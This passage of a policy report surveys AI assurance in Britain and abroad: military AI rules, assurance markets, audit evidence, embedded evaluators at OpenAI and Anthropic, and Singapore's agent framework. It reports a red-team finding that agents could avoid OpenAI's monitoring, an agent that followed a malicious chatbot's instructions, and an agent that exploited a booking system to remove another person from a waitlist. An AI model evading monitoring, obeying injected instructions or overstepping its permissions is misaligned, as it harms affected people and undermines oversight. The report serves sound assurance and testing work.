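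The American partnership could make JSP 936 hard to apply. Before the MOD uses AI developed abroad, the senior officer responsible must be satisfied that it meets British policy. If an American company won't reveal how it trained a model, the officer can ask for more tests, accept a documented risk or advise against using the system. Rejecting the system would be easier if Britain had an alternative. Cole and Wilkinson report that some British policymakers already worry about depending on the United States, including about "kill switches" that could disable equipment from abroad.

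In 2024, the MOD was also working through NATO, supporting the alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board as it developed a certification standard for responsible AI. A NATO certificate could bring British ideas into other countries' procurement, as SAPIENT has begun to do, but the MOD also planned to revise its own JSP 936 in light of the board's work.

### The summits, and a call for British guardrails

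The Netherlands and South Korea, two other middle powers, have concentrated on political agreement. They co-hosted the first summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023, and South Korea held the second in Seoul in September 2024. The first produced a call to action and the second a "Blueprint for Action", neither of which is legally binding. About 60 countries endorsed the blueprint, but China did not.

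Such texts can help officials agree on what they mean by human control, and diplomats can negotiate them faster than engineers can write a standard. But a government that endorses one still has to turn it into tests and contract terms before suppliers have anything to comply with. The blueprint, for example, sets no limit on how many aircraft the airbase team's camera may misidentify.

Cole and Wilkinson argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks on 14 October 2026 that Britain was investing in military AI without enough protection against its risks. The MOD's investment plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing, more openness about how the MOD applies its rules and a larger British role in international governance.

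They cite two recent attacks to support their case. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. In the war in Iran, an American strike hit a school, allegedly because of out-of-date data. An AI system reportedly identified the target, and the people checking it missed the error. If that account is right, requiring a human to approve each target would not have been enough, because the humans were relying on the same bad data as the machine.

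The MOD's own rules, in JSP 936, already require its teams to test AI and record where its data came from. But the MOD can adapt these rules, judges its own compliance and publishes little of the evidence. A testing requirement set by Parliament, with an inspector who could see secret results and report failures to ministers, would be harder to set aside when the armed forces wanted a system quickly. It could also delay equipment that soldiers urgently need. The MOD could limit delays by applying the strictest checks to systems that select or attack targets and leaving office chatbots to its existing procedures.

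## Britain's AI assurance industry, and whether certification improves safety

The Ministry of Defence struggles to find outside firms that can test its AI, and civilian buyers in Britain have the same problem. The government wants to solve it by growing a domestic assurance industry, which it also hopes will sell its services abroad. If a hospital in Leeds pays a British firm to test software that reads chest scans, the firm gains experience and a reference it can use when bidding for work at, say, a hospital in Toronto. British testing methods could spread this way without a standards committee voting on them.

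Britain already has a cyber security assurance industry that the government values at nearly £4 billion, so the commercial plan is plausible. Whether a bigger assurance industry would make AI safer is less certain. Research on auditing in other fields suggests that this depends heavily on who pays the auditors and whether anyone rechecks their work.

### What the 524 firms do

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market survey by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counted 524 firms that supplied AI assurance in Britain. They employed about 12,600 people and generated £1.01 billion of gross value added, the value of what they produced minus what they bought from other companies.

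| Type of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| AI developers that also supply assurance | 225 |
| Diversified firms | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| Companies that use AI and do assurance in-house | 33 |

Only 16 per cent of these firms specialise in AI assurance, and they produce £0.36 billion of the total. AI developers are the largest group. They know the technology well but have a reason to be lenient when they check their own products. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they wouldn't trust assurance that came only from a profit-making developer.

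The definition of assurance is also broad, covering consulting, training and advice on setting up procedures as well as technical tools for assessing AI systems. A firm that runs a course on AI governance counts alongside one that measures how often a scanner misses a tumour. DSIT does not give separate totals for advice and testing, so it is unclear how much of the £1.01 billion comes from testing. DSIT leaves out charities and universities because they don't sell commercial services.

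The £18.8 billion forecast for 2035 comes from the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which doesn't explain the calculation. The roadmap also mentions 161 "UK-based" assurance firms but doesn't explain why that number differs from the 524. Many of the other firms may have headquarters abroad.

An earlier and much lower forecast has a clearer basis. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, a summary by Frontier Economics, which produced the estimates for DSIT, puts the market at £6.53 billion in 2035 if it keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years. That implies growth of roughly 18.5 per cent a year from 2024, whereas reaching £18.8 billion would require about 30 per cent a year.

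The government makes the higher figure conditional on removing barriers to AI adoption. The minister responsible, Feryal Clark (2025), told Parliament that the market could be worth "as much as" £18.8 billion, but wrote "over" £18.8 billion in her foreword to the roadmap, published the same day. The figure measures sales more than safety, because a firm that approves every product can add as much to it as a firm that finds dangerous faults.

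### The trouble with quality

The UK government accepts in the roadmap that the quality of what these firms sell is unclear. Some certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but buyers can't easily judge them, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issues any. The government also cites a claim by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could result in harm. This makes the problem sound slightly worse than it is, because the figure includes tools that only mention or recommend such a measure, as DSIT explained in its 2024 survey.

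Buyers don't always push for better work either. DSIT found that most want assurance mainly to protect their reputation. A company with that aim may be happy with an assessor who asks easy questions, as long as the report looks respectable.

Good assessors need an unusual mix of skills, including machine learning, law and knowledge of the client's industry. Firms mostly train their own auditors because suitable courses are scarce or expensive. Assessors also have trouble getting information. The firm testing the chest-scan software might want to check whether the training data include enough scans of older patients, but the developer might refuse to share the data because they are confidential. The firm could still test the software on new scans, but it would know less about where to look for failures.

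One possible remedy in the roadmap is a standard for access to information, and the government gives IEEE 7001 as an example. IEEE 7001 is voluntary, but the roadmap mistakenly states that it requires all government-funded AI systems to meet transparency standards.

### Certifying people, processes or firms

The government considered several ways to help the Leeds hospital choose a competent tester. A professional body could certify or register the engineer who runs the test, as happens with accountants. A certifier could approve her procedure, such as her method for comparing error rates between groups of patients. Or UKAS could accredit her employer.

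Certifying the procedure comes closest to measuring the quality of the test, but the government thought it was too soon. Technical standards for testing AI are still developing, and a certificate could imply that experts agree on a method when they don't. Certification could also discourage a firm from improving its method, since the new version would need a new certificate. Certifying a computer security product under the Common Criteria scheme takes six months to a year on average, and many companies have decided against it because of the cost.

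Accrediting firms has a similar problem. Assurance firms do such different things that it would be hard to write one set of requirements for all of them, and there are few standards to accredit them against. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, points out in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that assurance firms can already use ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work, but leaves open whether AI needs something more.

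The remaining option was to certify people. The government put this first because it can begin with a code of ethics and a list of skills, without waiting for agreed tests. It could also borrow from the UK Cyber Security Council, which already sets professional standards for cyber security. Even so, the government thought creating a regulator for the profession right away would be premature, and suggested certifying auditors first.

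This order is practical, but it puts the easiest step first rather than the one most likely to catch a bad product. A qualified engineer may still have no agreed limit on how many tumours the software can miss. The roadmap also excludes certification of AI products, so under the government's plan the hospital would learn more about the tester than about the software.

The roadmap came with an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to find and reduce the risks of highly capable AI. Its first round was due to open in spring 2026. Clark told Parliament that the fund would focus on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy. The two aims overlap, but checking bank chatbots and detecting deception by a frontier model require quite different tools, and £11 million won't pay for many of both. An earlier government competition spent just over £500,000 on four teams working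 on bias.

### The consortium

In June 2026, the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to lay the groundwork for the profession. BCS, the chartered institute for computing professionals, leads it. The other founding organisations are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a research body that studies AI and society) and the Chartered Quality Institute. Two independent experts, the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith, complete the core group.

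The consortium has one year to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map the information that assurance firms need from clients. The mapping could matter most for safety, because assessors would find more problems if clients routinely had to show them past failures than if they saw only a policy document. But the consortium can't force clients to share information, and the government has promised only to "explore levers" for that later.

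Companies take part mainly through an industry advisory group. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) explains that the trade association leads this group to bring in businesses that build, buy and deploy AI, including those that make assurance tools. Their experience is valuable because a code that ignores how companies work will go unused. The same companies also have reasons to prefer modest requests for information and cheap qualifications.

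Other members have interests too. BCS had already called for the registration of AI assurance professionals and would be an obvious candidate to run a register. BSI sells certification. The consortium would lack much of the expertise it needs without these organisations, but the Ada Lovelace Institute is the only founding organisation whose main work is to study AI's effects on the public.

There is little output to judge so far. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, written later in 2026, still describes the code and skills framework as tasks to be done. In September, BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, told a software conference in Scotland that the AI industry needed to professionalise (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*).

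Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT, the department that launched the consortium. *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that most of DSIT's work went to a new business department under Jonathan Reynolds. Narayan, who launched the consortium as a junior minister, now attends cabinet, which should help the consortium.

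Ball (2026) reports in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the business department took over AI adoption, the culture department got the government's AI incubator, and a unit in the prime minister's office took charge of the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Ball found it unclear how much of this Narayan would oversee. The consortium probably belongs with AI adoption, since ministers announced it in a package on adoption. Its year ends in June 2027, and the government has not committed to a permanent professional body.

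### How UKAS checks the checkers

The government's plan for people is new, but accreditation of organisations that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management-system standard, is already under way. A chatbot company, for example, hires a certifier such as BSI's commercial arm to audit how it manages AI. UKAS assesses the certifier against another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which requires competent auditors, impartial decisions and consistent procedures. It also prohibits certifiers from selling advice on management systems, so a firm can't design a client's system and then certify it.

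As well as reviewing paperwork, UKAS has its own assessor watch the certifier's auditors at work on a client, in what it calls a witnessed assessment. If an auditor accepted the chatbot maker's risk assessment without asking for any test results, the UKAS assessor could challenge the certifier about it. But UKAS would not test the chatbot, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate for the certifier to apply.

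In September 2025, UKAS had seven certifiers close to accreditation and another 12 waiting. It was observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. The first seven included BSI, the American firm Schellman and the British arm of TÜV, so the business was international from the start. But accreditation is optional. A certifier can issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without it, so customers have to know to check whether a certifier is accredited.

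UKAS also helped set up the AI Quality Infrastructure (AIQI) Consortium, an international group of accreditation bodies, certifiers, standards organisations and research institutes. UKAS worked on this with the City of London and the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and also sits on the new British one, wants countries to recognise each other's AI certificates and harmonise their testing.

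Mutual recognition would save the chatbot maker from paying for a second audit in, say, South Korea, and would make British certificates easier to sell, but it would not make the audit stricter. As with vehicle approvals, countries would have to accept certificates from the country with the weakest audits, unless they regularly checked each other's work. Mutual recognition would also do little to help companies sell high-risk AI systems in the EU, where ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

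Harmonised tests would be more useful than recognition of certificates. If British and Korean laboratories ran the same test on the same chatbot and got very different error rates, they would know that at least one of them had made a mistake. The National Physical Laboratory is setting up a Centre for AI Measurement that could help harmonise tests.

Demand is another difficulty. techUK reports that investors and insurers have begun to ask for evidence of assurance, but Karner and colleagues found that limited demand and supply were holding back the market among defence and security buyers. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, the Ada Lovelace Institute argues that certification schemes will need support from policymakers, possibly including subsidies, before enough people use them. Subsidies would produce more certificates, but certifiers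 might not issue them honestly. There is unusually good evidence on this problem from India.

### Who pays the auditor? The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to have their air and water pollution audited every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, which is how most certification works. The auditors already needed official approval. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement.

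The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to new rules for two years. Auditors were assigned to these factories at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, whereas the factories had previously chosen and paid their own. Independent engineers returned to some factories to repeat the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining factories carried on as before.

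Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that some auditors had made up the numbers.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The worst polluters made most of the cuts.

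Auditors who worked under both sets of rules reported more truthfully under the new ones, so better training doesn't explain the result. They already knew how to measure smoke but had no reason to report what they found.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from central payment and how much from the repeat measurements or the bonus. A regulator also received the reports and could punish factories, in the worst cases by closing them. Without a regulator able to act on them, honest reports might not have reduced pollution.

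### Do certified workplaces have fewer injuries?

Certification against management standards has a more mixed record. Levine and Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California. It matched companies that had adopted ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard, with similar companies that had not, and followed both groups over time.

The companies with ISO 9001 certification were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Certification was much more clearly associated with business success than with safety, which isn't surprising, since a factory can make excellent products in unsafe conditions.

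A standard specifically about safety did better. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examined OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety management standard that BSI published and ISO has since replaced with its own. The study combined records from some of the world's largest certifiers with official injury data from American workplaces.

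Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than others. But after allowing for that difference, the researchers found that certification reduced cases of injury and illness by about 20 per cent.

This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned certificates at random. A new manager who cared about safety might have applied for the certificate and also replaced the old machines, so some of the machines' effect would appear to come from the certificate. But a 20 per cent reduction is large enough to take seriously, and it shows that a management-system standard can do more than generate documents.

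### What carries over to AI

ISO/IEC 42001 falls between these two standards. It requires companies to consider harm to people, so it focuses more on safety than ISO 9001 does, but it also covers many other concerns. The injuries that OHSAS 18001 was meant to prevent were easier to detect than many of the harms AI can cause. A factory manager soon finds out if a worker loses a finger, and American employers have to record such injuries. By contrast, the maker of a hiring tool may never learn that the tool rejected a good applicant. The company then has less to learn from, and researchers have no comparable records with which to repeat Toffel's work.

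The Gujarat result applies more directly, and it suggests a weakness in current British proposals, under which companies would go on choosing and paying their own assessors. The consortium is working on assessors' ethics and skills, but Gujarat's auditors had the skills and were still unreliable while the factories chose and paid them. A professional code might help if the profession expelled members for false reports, but someone would first have to discover that a report was false. UKAS's witnessed assessments provide some independent checking, though auditors are likely to be more careful when UKAS is observing them.

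Britain could copy the experiment on a small scale. For example, 60 companies that sell hiring software could pay into a common fund, which would assign each of them an assessor at random. The National Physical Laboratory could rerun the tests for 12 of the companies without telling the assessors which ones, and the fund could drop assessors whose results were badly wrong. This would be easier in one way than checking chimneys, because smoke changes from day to day, while a laboratory can run the same test on a stored copy of the software if the company keeps one and grants access.

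The assessors would also need something definite to measure. Gujarat had a legal limit for particulates, so a recheck could prove an auditor wrong. If an AI assessor reports only that a company's risk management is "appropriate", another assessor can disagree but can't show that the first one lied. A test-method standard would help even without a pass mark, because it would give assessors a number that others could check.

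### Assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

While Britain was preparing a code of ethics, two American developers gave outside assessors far more access than most certifiers get. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. The company can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

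OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research as assessors. Apollo started in London and is known for testing whether models deceive their users and developers. Each assessor agrees a scope with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

There are signs that this kind of access changes companies' conduct. Before OpenAI announced the agreements, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing how the company monitored its internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which models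 learn by trial and error. It now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its own *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

OpenAI might have made the change anyway, so it can't be credited entirely to the outside researchers. But they identified a specific gap that the company has since closed, which is better evidence of influence on safety than any yet available for ISO/IEC 42001.

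The redaction rights are a weakness. METR used its access to Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publication could help other developers go faster. That may well be a good reason, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see.

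Both developers agreed to this access voluntarily, on different terms, and each chose its own assessors. No technical standard required it. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't oblige a developer to let outsiders examine its unreleased models or training runs, and Anthropic, an early user of the standard, still had to negotiate METR's access separately.

That arrangement is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one. Reputation may keep these assessors more honest than the factory auditors were, because METR and Apollo would lose most of their influence if other researchers caught them hiding a serious problem. The larger risk is that a developer unhappy with an assessor's reports narrows the assessor's scope or picks a different one next time.

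Political pressure is now adding to these private agreements. Six American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These commitments are voluntary too. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some companies may appoint auditors before they know what the auditors must check.

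Britain's consortium could turn its map of the information that assessors need into a list of minimum contract terms, such as access to unreleased models, the right to publish and a limit on redactions. Apollo's experience inside OpenAI would be a good source for the list. A developer could still refuse the terms, but it would have to do so openly, and a government or large company buying its models could make them a condition of the sale.

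## Singapore, South Korea, Japan and Canada: other routes to influence

Singapore accredited its first five AI testing companies on 14 October 2026, while Britain's consortium was still working on a code of ethics for AI assessors. By then Singapore had spent more than four years developing ways to test AI and giving them away. South Korea has concentrated on leading roles in international committees, and Japan on a public questionnaire for AI developers. Canada has a small standards programme, and three researchers have proposed that it lead a coalition with Britain.

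### How AI Verify works

AI Verify is a free kit for testing AI systems. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, launched it with the country's privacy regulator in May 2022 and made the code open source a year later. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, now runs it. Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines were among the companies that advised on the content. IMDA can change the kit without a vote by other countries.

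The kit combines a checklist with software tests. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, the checklist has 106 checks across 11 principles, including 17 on safety and one on explainability. Each check names a process and the evidence for it. Under transparency, for example, a company should have a policy on what it tells consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. A company can therefore satisfy much of the checklist with paperwork, as it can with ISO/IEC 42001.

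The software tests measure the model itself. To test a model that approves loans, for example, a bank loads the model file and data on past borrowers. The toolkit runs the data through the model and examines its decisions without looking at its inner workings. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists tests of fairness, explainability and robustness for models that work with images or tables of data.

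The fairness tests compare error rates between groups. In this invented example, the bank has records of 1,000 younger and 1,000 older borrowers:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid their loans | 800 | 600 |
| Repaid, and the model approves them | 720 | 540 |
| Defaulted, and the model approves them | 40 | 80 |
| Good borrowers the model rejects | 10% | 10% |
| Approved borrowers who repaid | 95% | 87% |

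The model wrongly rejects the same share of good borrowers in both groups, and wrongly approves the same share of bad ones (20 per cent). But an approval is a less reliable sign of repayment for older borrowers. When groups repay at different rates, a model that makes mistakes can't equalise all three measures. The bank chooses which measure to use, with guidance from the toolkit.

For explainability, the toolkit can estimate how much each input, such as income or postcode, contributed to a decision. For robustness, it changes the data slightly to try to fool the model, and compares the model's accuracy before and after. With images, it might blur them instead.

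The toolkit then produces a report with the test results and a summary of the checklist. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Verify Testing Ecosystem* notes that the toolkit gives no pass or fail grade. A bank whose model drops from 90 to 60 per cent accuracy under small changes still gets a report, and can decide whether the drop is acceptable. Companies can run the tests on their own computers, which protects confidential data, but a customer then has to trust that the company tested the same model it sells.

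### Mapping the kit to American and ISO documents

Singapore has published "crosswalks", tables that match AI Verify's checks to parts of other documents. IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produced one for NIST's AI risk framework in 2023 and another for its guidance on generative AI in May 2025, according to the AI Verify Foundation. Another table covers ISO/IEC 42001. Wael Diab, the American chair of ISO and IEC's AI committee, praised it as support for "global harmonisation in a practical way".

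The bank can use the table to see which AI Verify evidence it can reuse in an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. This saves work and makes Singapore's toolkit more attractive to companies that already follow American or ISO documents. But the table doesn't earn the bank a certificate or add any of Singapore's wording to those documents.

### What the pilot found

The software tests for loan models don't suit chatbots, whose answers are free text, so in February 2025 IMDA and the foundation began a pilot for generative AI applications. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the pilot paired 17 organisations that had deployed such applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Twelve of the applications were for internal users and five for external users. Changi General Hospital submitted a program that summarises medical reports, and Changi Airport submitted a virtual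 assistant. One measure for the assistant was how many of the requests it refused should have been answered.

Testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content. Most wrote or collected test questions for the particular application, because a public dataset can't show whether a hospital's software has misread that hospital's reports. An international standard can therefore set out how to build a test and report the results, but it can't supply the questions for every application.

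Marking the answers was also difficult. The AI Verify Foundation counts 14 cases in which testers used a language model as a judge and 13 in which they used human reviewers, often to check the judge. Suppose 40 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A judge that catches 80 per cent of the wrong answers but also rejects 5 per cent of the right ones will flag 32 wrong answers and 48 right ones. The measured error rate will be 8 per cent, twice the true rate. People would have to check a sample to discover this.

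The pilot's summary gives no error rates for the applications, so it is more useful as a guide to testing than as evidence about their safety. A permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed in July 2025. It has supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026*.

### What Singapore asks of companies that use agents

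Singapore launched guidance on AI agents at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from MDDI, the country's digital ministry. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May and incorporates comments from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

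The retailer's refund agent, used earlier to illustrate the European security standard EN 304 223, also shows how the framework applies. The retailer should first assess the risk by considering how much harm a wrong refund would do, whether it could get the money back and how much the agent decides for itself. It should then limit what the agent can reach. If the agent does not need the payroll system, the retailer should block its access rather than just tell it to stay out, because it may not follow the instruction. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person or department that is accountable for it, and no more authority than the person it acts for.

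The framework goes further than EN 304 223 on human oversight. It advises companies to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments, and to check on the people who give that approval. If a retail clerk rejects almost none of the refunds an AI agent proposes, or approves each one within seconds, he may have stopped reading them, or the agent may be very good. The retailer could find out by including a few refunds that are obviously wrong.

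Before release, the retailer should test the agent's whole sequence of actions, and repeat the tests because an agent may behave differently each time. It should then release the agent gradually and set alerts for suspicious patterns. An alert for too many repeated actions in a short time, for example, could catch an agent that refunds the same order 40 times.

An incident in Australia shows why the sequence matters. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that an agent asked to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the agent secured a place could have counted this as a success. The toolkit, which IMDA announced on 14 October, checks which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it respected its permissions.

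One case study in IMDA's framework describes Dayos, an automation company that lets an agent handle 60 per cent of its internal IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. This is a sensible division, though Dayos chose the categories itself and the framework sets no limit on how often the agent may be wrong.

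In a trial with Google, Singapore's agencies tested agents that operate a computer as a person would. One helped people apply for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it included personal details that the application didn't need. Another had to question outside chatbots, and it sometimes followed a malicious chatbot's instructions to open arbitrary web pages. IMDA suggests remedies such as a list of permitted websites, but doesn't say in its account whether Google changed the product.

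### From a national toolkit to an ISO project

Singapore is now trying to get its AI testing methods into an international standard. In April 2026, it hosted a meeting of ISO and IEC's AI committee and promoted ISO/IEC 42119-8, its proposal for testing generative AI. The proposal covers benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It builds on AI Verify and the sandbox, according to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

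Singapore's proposal for testing generative AI systems is an approved project for a technical specification, not a full standard, although the press release calls it a new international standard. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* gives "AWI TS", the formal label for such a project. The content can still change a great deal.

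Singapore also used the meeting to train standards experts from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose working group on AI governance it leads. Singapore has only one vote in ISO, so it has an obvious reason to help its neighbours use theirs. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, argue that forums such as this meeting gain power by bringing countries together, and that they rely on training where others rely on penalties. They base this on 327 official documents, which are good evidence of what governments intend but not of what companies do.

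### South Korea: red teaming, a summit and a law

South Korea started work on red teaming before Singapore did. Its Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government laboratory, leads the drafting of ISO/IEC 42119-7, an earlier part of the same series that covers only red teaming. The two projects overlap, so the committee will have to make sure testers don't end up with two sets of instructions.

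A common method would be valuable because the result of red teaming depends on how hard the testers try. If one attack in 200 works against a chatbot, a team that makes 100 independent attempts has about a 39 per cent chance of finding a successful attack, while a team that makes 1,000 has a more than 99 per cent chance. A report that testers found no weakness therefore means little unless it also states how many attempts they made and what kinds.

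In December 2025, ISO, IEC and the ITU held an International AI Standards Summit in Seoul, where South Korea had hosted a summit on military AI the year before. In a statement, the three organisations promised more attention to human rights, wider participation and help for countries with less expertise. These promises concern how standards bodies work and contain no requirements that developers could test their systems against. The summit gave South Korea visibility, but the country's red-teaming editors will probably have more influence on what companies are asked to do.

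South Korea also has a general AI law, which Singapore's programme lacks. The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the day Singapore launched its agent framework. The act lets the science ministry issue AI standards and recommend them to companies. Companies are supposed to seek verification or certification before they offer "high-impact" AI, for uses such as health care and hiring, and public bodies must give priority to products that have been verified or certified.

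This resembles the procurement preference that South Korea attached to its certification mark in the 1960s. It may matter more than the Act's penalties, since fines reach only 30 million won (about $20,000) and the government promised a grace period of at least a year. If the ministry recommends the finished red-teaming standard, a Korean laboratory will have helped write a test that gives products an advantage with public buyers. That would be a stronger position than Britain has with EN 304 223, but only if public bodies actually buy products that meet the standard.

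### Japan: a form for developers to fill in

Japan got numerical requirements into the UN's vehicle rules, but for AI in general it has asked companies to describe their practices. It used its 2023 G7 presidency to start the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD runs the reporting framework, in which organisations answer the same questions about how they apply the code.

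The 2026 version asks specifically about agents. Russo and Choi (2026), in *Governing agentic AI*, analysed reports from 31 organisations, of which 26 build or deploy agents:

| What the 26 organisations report | Number |
|---|---|
| Specific practices to identify risks from agents | 20 |
| How they handle agents in risk management throughout a system's life | 16 |
| Risk assessments that cover the whole system as well as the model | 8 |

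The last figure is the most worrying. The model inside the refund agent might do well in every test of its answers and still pay the wrong person, because the danger comes from its connection to the payment system. Being small doesn't excuse a firm from assessing this risk. One very small firm reported that it assesses each AI tool for "what it could do without human action".

The true number could be higher than eight, since some organisations may assess the whole system without mentioning it. It could also be lower, because the organisations are describing their own conduct. They volunteered to report, so they are probably more careful than the average developer.

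The form's advantage is that a company can complete it before anyone has agreed on a test. Customers can also compare the answers, so a bank choosing between two suppliers can ask why only one assesses what its agent is connected to. But a developer can take part by answering every question honestly, without changing any of its practices.

### Canada: a small programme and a proposed coalition

Canada's 2021 budget gave the Standards Council of Canada C$8.6 million over five years to develop AI standards and encourage their use. The council represents Canada in ISO and also accredits certifiers, two jobs that Britain divides between BSI and UKAS. Canada's best position is in the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, where a Canadian convenes the group responsible for ISO/IEC 42001.

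In RUSI's *Collaborative AI Governance* (2024), Ann Fitz-Gerald, Carsten Maple and Halyna Padalko proposed that Canada and Britain lead a coalition of "middle economies" to influence global AI standards. They argued that both countries have strong AI research, similar legal systems and a reputation as trustworthy partners. The coalition would then grow, and they mentioned the Netherlands, Australia, South Korea, New Zealand and Japan as possible members.

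The proposal is weakest on standards. Its five areas for joint work are data protection, cyber security, start-ups, training and health care. It doesn't identify a text that the coalition should write or a committee where its members should vote together. It also cites Canada's proposed AI and Data Act as a sign of progress, but that bill died in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued.

A coalition could still help its members agree in advance on which ISO drafts to support and share the cost of sending experts. The red-teaming projects would be a good place to start, since South Korea and Singapore already lead them.

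### Rivals and partners for Britain

| Country | Main export | What could make a developer use it |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Tools and test methods | Customers who ask for results |
| South Korea | Leadership of a red-teaming standard | Preference in Korean public purchasing |
| Japan | A reporting form | Reputation, and comparison with rivals |
| Canada | A proposed coalition, and committee experts | Nothing yet |

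Britain competes most directly with Singapore, mainly over AI assurance. The British government judged that AI assurance firms were too varied for one set of accreditation requirements. Singapore avoided this problem by accrediting each firm only for particular kinds of test, as AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) explains. The accreditation is free and lasts a year. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, it does not guarantee that a system the firm has tested is safe.

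Applicants to the scheme must commit to doing business in Singapore. The Edge Singapore reports that Advai, a British testing company, expressed early interest, but it wasn't in the first group of five. If the scheme becomes well known, British testers may need a presence in Singapore to win customers in Asia. ST Engineering also plans to open a centre there in 2027 to check the software in drones, humanoid robots and robotaxis.

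Britain is ahead in certifying companies' management of AI. BSI (2025) announced in November that it was the first certifier UKAS had accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, and it also holds Dutch accreditation. Singapore has its own accreditation programme for the same standard, so certifiers it accredits could compete with BSI for clients.

In committees, rivalry and cooperation are hard to separate. Britain holds both convenorships of the joint working group on testing, so South Korean and Singaporean experts may draft the text while British convenors decide how the group spends its time. All three countries gain if the group produces a test that laboratories can repeat.

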